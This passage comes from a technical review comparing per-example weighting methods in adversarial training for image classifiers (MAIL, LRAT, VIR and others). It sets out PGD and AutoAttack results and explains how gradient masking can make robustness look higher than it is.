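Mild weights are one possible reason. MAIL-TRADES gives every image a meaningful weight, while the steeper curve in MAIL-AT can reduce an image's weight almost to zero. The exact curve seems unimportant. When Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced it with two weights, 0.8 for vulnerable images and 0.2 for the rest, accuracy under AutoAttack was almost unchanged at 50.30%.

They also tried a hinge function, which gives some images a weight of exactly zero. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points under AutoAttack but only 1.5 under PGD. As printed, though, the hinge gives zero weight to the most vulnerable images, the opposite of what MAIL intends. The result shows that removing the KL penalty from those images is harmful, but it provides little evidence about steep weights in MAIL's usual direction.

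Mild weighting can't be the whole explanation, because MAIL-MART uses the same slope and bias as MAIL-TRADES and still loses 1.2 points. MAIL-MART weights the boosted cross-entropy, and the other four losing versions also weight a loss that contains the label. MAIL-TRADES weights only the KL term, so the natural loss still trains the network at full strength to predict every image's label confidently. That would keep it from making the low-confidence predictions that weaken PGD. Moving MAIL's weights from the KL term to the natural loss in TRADES, with everything else unchanged, would test this.

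The training attack also matters less in MAIL-TRADES. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained both methods on examples from PGD and from the KL attack. Under AutoAttack, MAIL-TRADES had an accuracy of 49.90% when trained with PGD and 50.60% with KL, while MAIL-AT had 44.22% with PGD and 32.10% with KL. MAIL-AT reached 37.20% when trained on Carlini–Wagner examples, which is further evidence that the training attack doesn't explain the failures of loss weighting.

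How much MAIL-TRADES really gains is less clear, because natural accuracy usually falls.

| Dataset and network | Natural accuracy, TRADES | Natural accuracy, MAIL-TRADES | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, MAIL-TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.00% | 81.84% | 48.10% | 50.60% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.36% | 84.00% | 53.40% | 53.90% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 93.65% | 89.68% | 45.74% | 49.10% |
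| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.73% | 60.13% | 24.90% | 24.80% |

On the ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, MAIL-TRADES gains 2.5 points of robustness over TRADES but loses 2.2 points of natural accuracy. Raising β in ordinary TRADES produces a similar trade-off, at least under PGD, so a fair comparison would tune β until TRADES had the same natural accuracy as MAIL-TRADES. On the larger network, the robustness gain falls to half a point for about the same loss of natural accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 there is no gain.

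### Weights that depend on the attack

*Local Reweighting* begins by observing that GAIRAT gives about four fifths of the training images a weight below 0.2. That would be reasonable if those images were safe, but the fifth of images most vulnerable to PGD differs from the fifth most vulnerable to Carlini–Wagner, so an image that looks safe under the training attack may need protection against another.

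The proposed method, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), makes two adversarial copies of each image, one with PGD and one with the Carlini–Wagner attack. Each copy gets the weight

w = 2 · √(1 − V)

where V is the true class's probability on the PGD copy and the probability margin on the Carlini–Wagner copy. If the two weights add up to less than 0.1, the natural image's loss makes up the difference, so no image drops out of training. The method then rescales the weights so that the average total per image is 1.

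These weights vary much less between images than GAIRAT's. If both copies of each image had the probabilities given earlier for the attacked images, the combined weight before rescaling would be 2.94 for the ship and 4.63 for the deer, whereas GAIRAT gives the deer thousands of times the ship's weight.

| Network | Method | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AT | 51.16% | 49.74% | 48.57% |
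| ResNet-18 | GAIRAT | 56.29% | 45.77% | 32.57% |
| ResNet-18 | LRAT | 53.01% | 50.49% | 48.60% |
| WideResNet-32-10 | AT | 53.13% | 52.26% | 46.21% |
| WideResNet-32-10 | LRAT | 55.01% | 53.72% | 46.13% |

LRAT avoids GAIRAT's collapse, but it is no more robust than AT under AutoAttack. Its gains are limited to the two attacks it trains on. The same is true of the TRADES version, which reaches 48.24% on the ResNet-18 and 52.17% on the WideResNet, compared with 48.15% and 52.14% for TRADES. LRAT also takes considerably more computation than AT because it runs two attacks on every image.

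The paper credits part of LRAT's performance to the minimum weight, because accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.80% without it and 48.60% with it. This is hard to believe, because under the formula an image's weight reaches the minimum only if the network gives the true class a probability above 0.999 on both adversarial copies, which should be rare. The paper's five repetitions varied the random start of the test attack but apparently not the training, so the 0.8-point difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

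### VIR

VIR also avoids the collapse. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues report these accuracies under AutoAttack, averaged over four runs.

| Dataset and network | AT | VIR-AT | TRADES | VIR-TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.92% | 48.21% | 48.32% | 51.03% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.90% | 51.94% | 53.09% | 54.55% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.94% | 45.91% | 45.64% | 50.06% |
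| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.75% | 24.73% | 24.83% | 26.25% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 18.06% | 18.42% | 16.81% | 18.68% |

VIR-AT is 2.7 to 6.8 points more robust than AT under PGD, yet it never gains more than 0.4 points under AutoAttack. (MWPB added 2.24 points to AT on a WideResNet-34-10.)

Increasing the minimum weight c in VIR's formula brings the weights closer together. The last row, AT, weights all examples equally.

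| Minimum weight | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.20% | 47.32% |
| 0.007 (VIR-AT) | 56.42% | 48.21% |
| 0.1 | 53.52% | 48.17% |
| AT | 51.58% | 47.92% |

As the weights become more equal, accuracy under PGD falls by more than five points, while accuracy under AutoAttack changes by at most a point. Nearly all of the apparent gain from unequal weights is therefore specific to PGD.

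Using only VIR's score for uncertainty about the natural image raised accuracy under PGD to 54.50% but lowered it under AutoAttack to 45.48%, well below AT. Using only the score for the damage done by the attack left the network about as robust as AT under both. Weighting by uncertainty about the natural image evidently makes PGD overestimate robustness, and adding the second score reduces this effect.

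VIR-TRADES makes a real gain on every dataset, but much of it may come from the stronger KL penalty rather than the unequal weights. In one of the paper's tests, the scale a was reduced from 8 to 1, which makes the weights nearly equal (the ship's would be about 1.62 and the deer's 1.71). That version still reached 50.08% under AutoAttack, which is 1.76 points of the 2.71-point gain, or about two thirds. The other 0.95 points may come from the unequal weights, though raising a also strengthens the average penalty.

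A stronger penalty normally lowers natural accuracy, and VIR-TRADES did lose 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18 and 2.9 on SVHN. But on Tiny ImageNet it gained 2.1 points of natural accuracy as well as robustness, and on the WideResNet it lost only 0.25. A larger β alone would probably not produce those results.

### Worst-case weights

*Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* tested three versions of its method, which search for the perturbation using plain gradient steps, PGD's sign steps or the Adam optimiser. On CIFAR-10, the plain-gradient version raised accuracy under twenty-step PGD from AT's 49.29% to 57.65%. Under AutoAttack, it raised accuracy only from 45.22% to 45.58%, and the other two versions scored about a point below AT.

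Other datasets gave mixed results under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | AT | Sign steps | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 46.27% | 48.32% | 49.13% |
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 32.58% | 33.71% | 34.59% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 57.83% | 57.25% | 57.70% |

The gains on SVHN and STL-10 are the best evidence that weighting the adversarial cross-entropy can produce real robustness. However, the method also accounts for how the best perturbation changes with the network's parameters, so testing it with equal weights would show how much the weights contribute.

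The paper's main claim is that worst-case weights protect the weakest classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the most vulnerable 30% of classes rose from 28.35% to 40.13% with plain gradient steps. But the paper measured this with twenty-step PGD, under which the overall gain was more than eight points, compared with 0.4 under a stronger attack. Some of the benefit for weak classes may also disappear under the stronger attack.

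### When TRADES overstates its own robustness

Masking also affects base methods without per-example weights. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES runs that differ only in random seed can produce very different results. The table shows two ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-100 with β = 3.

| Run | Natural accuracy | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
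|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A researcher who chose between these runs by their accuracy under PGD would pick the worse one. The paper calls a run unstable when its accuracy is at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. In unstable runs, the loss is jagged around each image, so successive PGD steps point in conflicting directions.

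The paper traces the problem to the KL term, which the network can keep small by making the TRADES attack ineffective. In one unstable run, training accuracy was briefly higher on attacked images than on natural images, so the attack was making the images easier to classify.

The risk of instability depends strongly on β, the batch size, the learning rate and the dataset. On CIFAR-100, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at both β = 1 and β = 3, and one of ten was unstable at β = 6. At β = 3, none of ten runs was unstable when either the batch size was raised to 512 or the learning rate was lowered to 0.01. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, with one of six runs unstable at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6.

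A simple repair worked in the paper's tests. After each epoch, the training procedure measures how far the attack is from a point where it can no longer raise the loss. If that distance is too large, it adds Gaussian noise to the images in the next ten batches, which pushes the network out of the jagged region. With the same seeds, the repair raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to that of normal runs.

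This instability is unlikely to explain the gains of MAIL-TRADES or VIR-TRADES. A collapsed baseline would make any weighted version look good, but the TRADES baselines in both papers lose only about five points on CIFAR-100 between PGD and AutoAttack, as normal runs do. A small weight on an image's KL term acts like a small β for that image, so steeper weights that nearly removed the penalty from most images might cause the same instability. None of these papers tested weights that steep.

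### RobustBench and generated data

On the public leaderboard, weighted training is far behind methods that use large networks and generated images. Hitaj and colleagues report that GAIRAT's original model, trained with extra images labelled by another network, scored 59% under AutoAttack. This is no better than TRADES, which reached 59.45% with 500,000 extra images in *Uncovering the Limits*. When training with extra data, the GAIRAT paper used both Carlini–Wagner and PGD examples, which may be why this model avoided the collapse of the versions trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

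Carlini, a security researcher, reproduced part of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking in about 2024. The top two models scored 71.07% and 70.69%, and both had trained on 50 million synthetic images. Their papers are about network architecture and better image generators, not per-example weights. By 2026, 70.69% ranked fifth. RobustBench accepts results from attacks adapted to a particular defence as well as AutoAttack scores, so a model that resists AutoAttack can still lose its position.

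Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues combined weighting with generated data, training a WideResNet-28-10 for 400 epochs on 20 million images from a diffusion model.

| Method | Natural accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 91.56% | 66.23% | 62.42% |
| VIR-AT | 92.69% | 67.98% | 62.95% |
| TRADES | 90.33% | 65.74% | 63.03% |
| VIR-TRADES | 89.73% | 67.23% | 64.31% |

VIR adds 0.53 points to AT and 1.28 to TRADES under AutoAttack. The gain for AT is larger than on CIFAR-10 alone and comes with higher natural accuracy, so loss weights may do less harm when the network trains on more varied images. The gain for TRADES is again hard to separate from the effect of the stronger penalty. The data matter much more than the weights. The unweighted TRADES network here is about ten points more robust than the WideResNet-34-10 that the same team trained without generated images.
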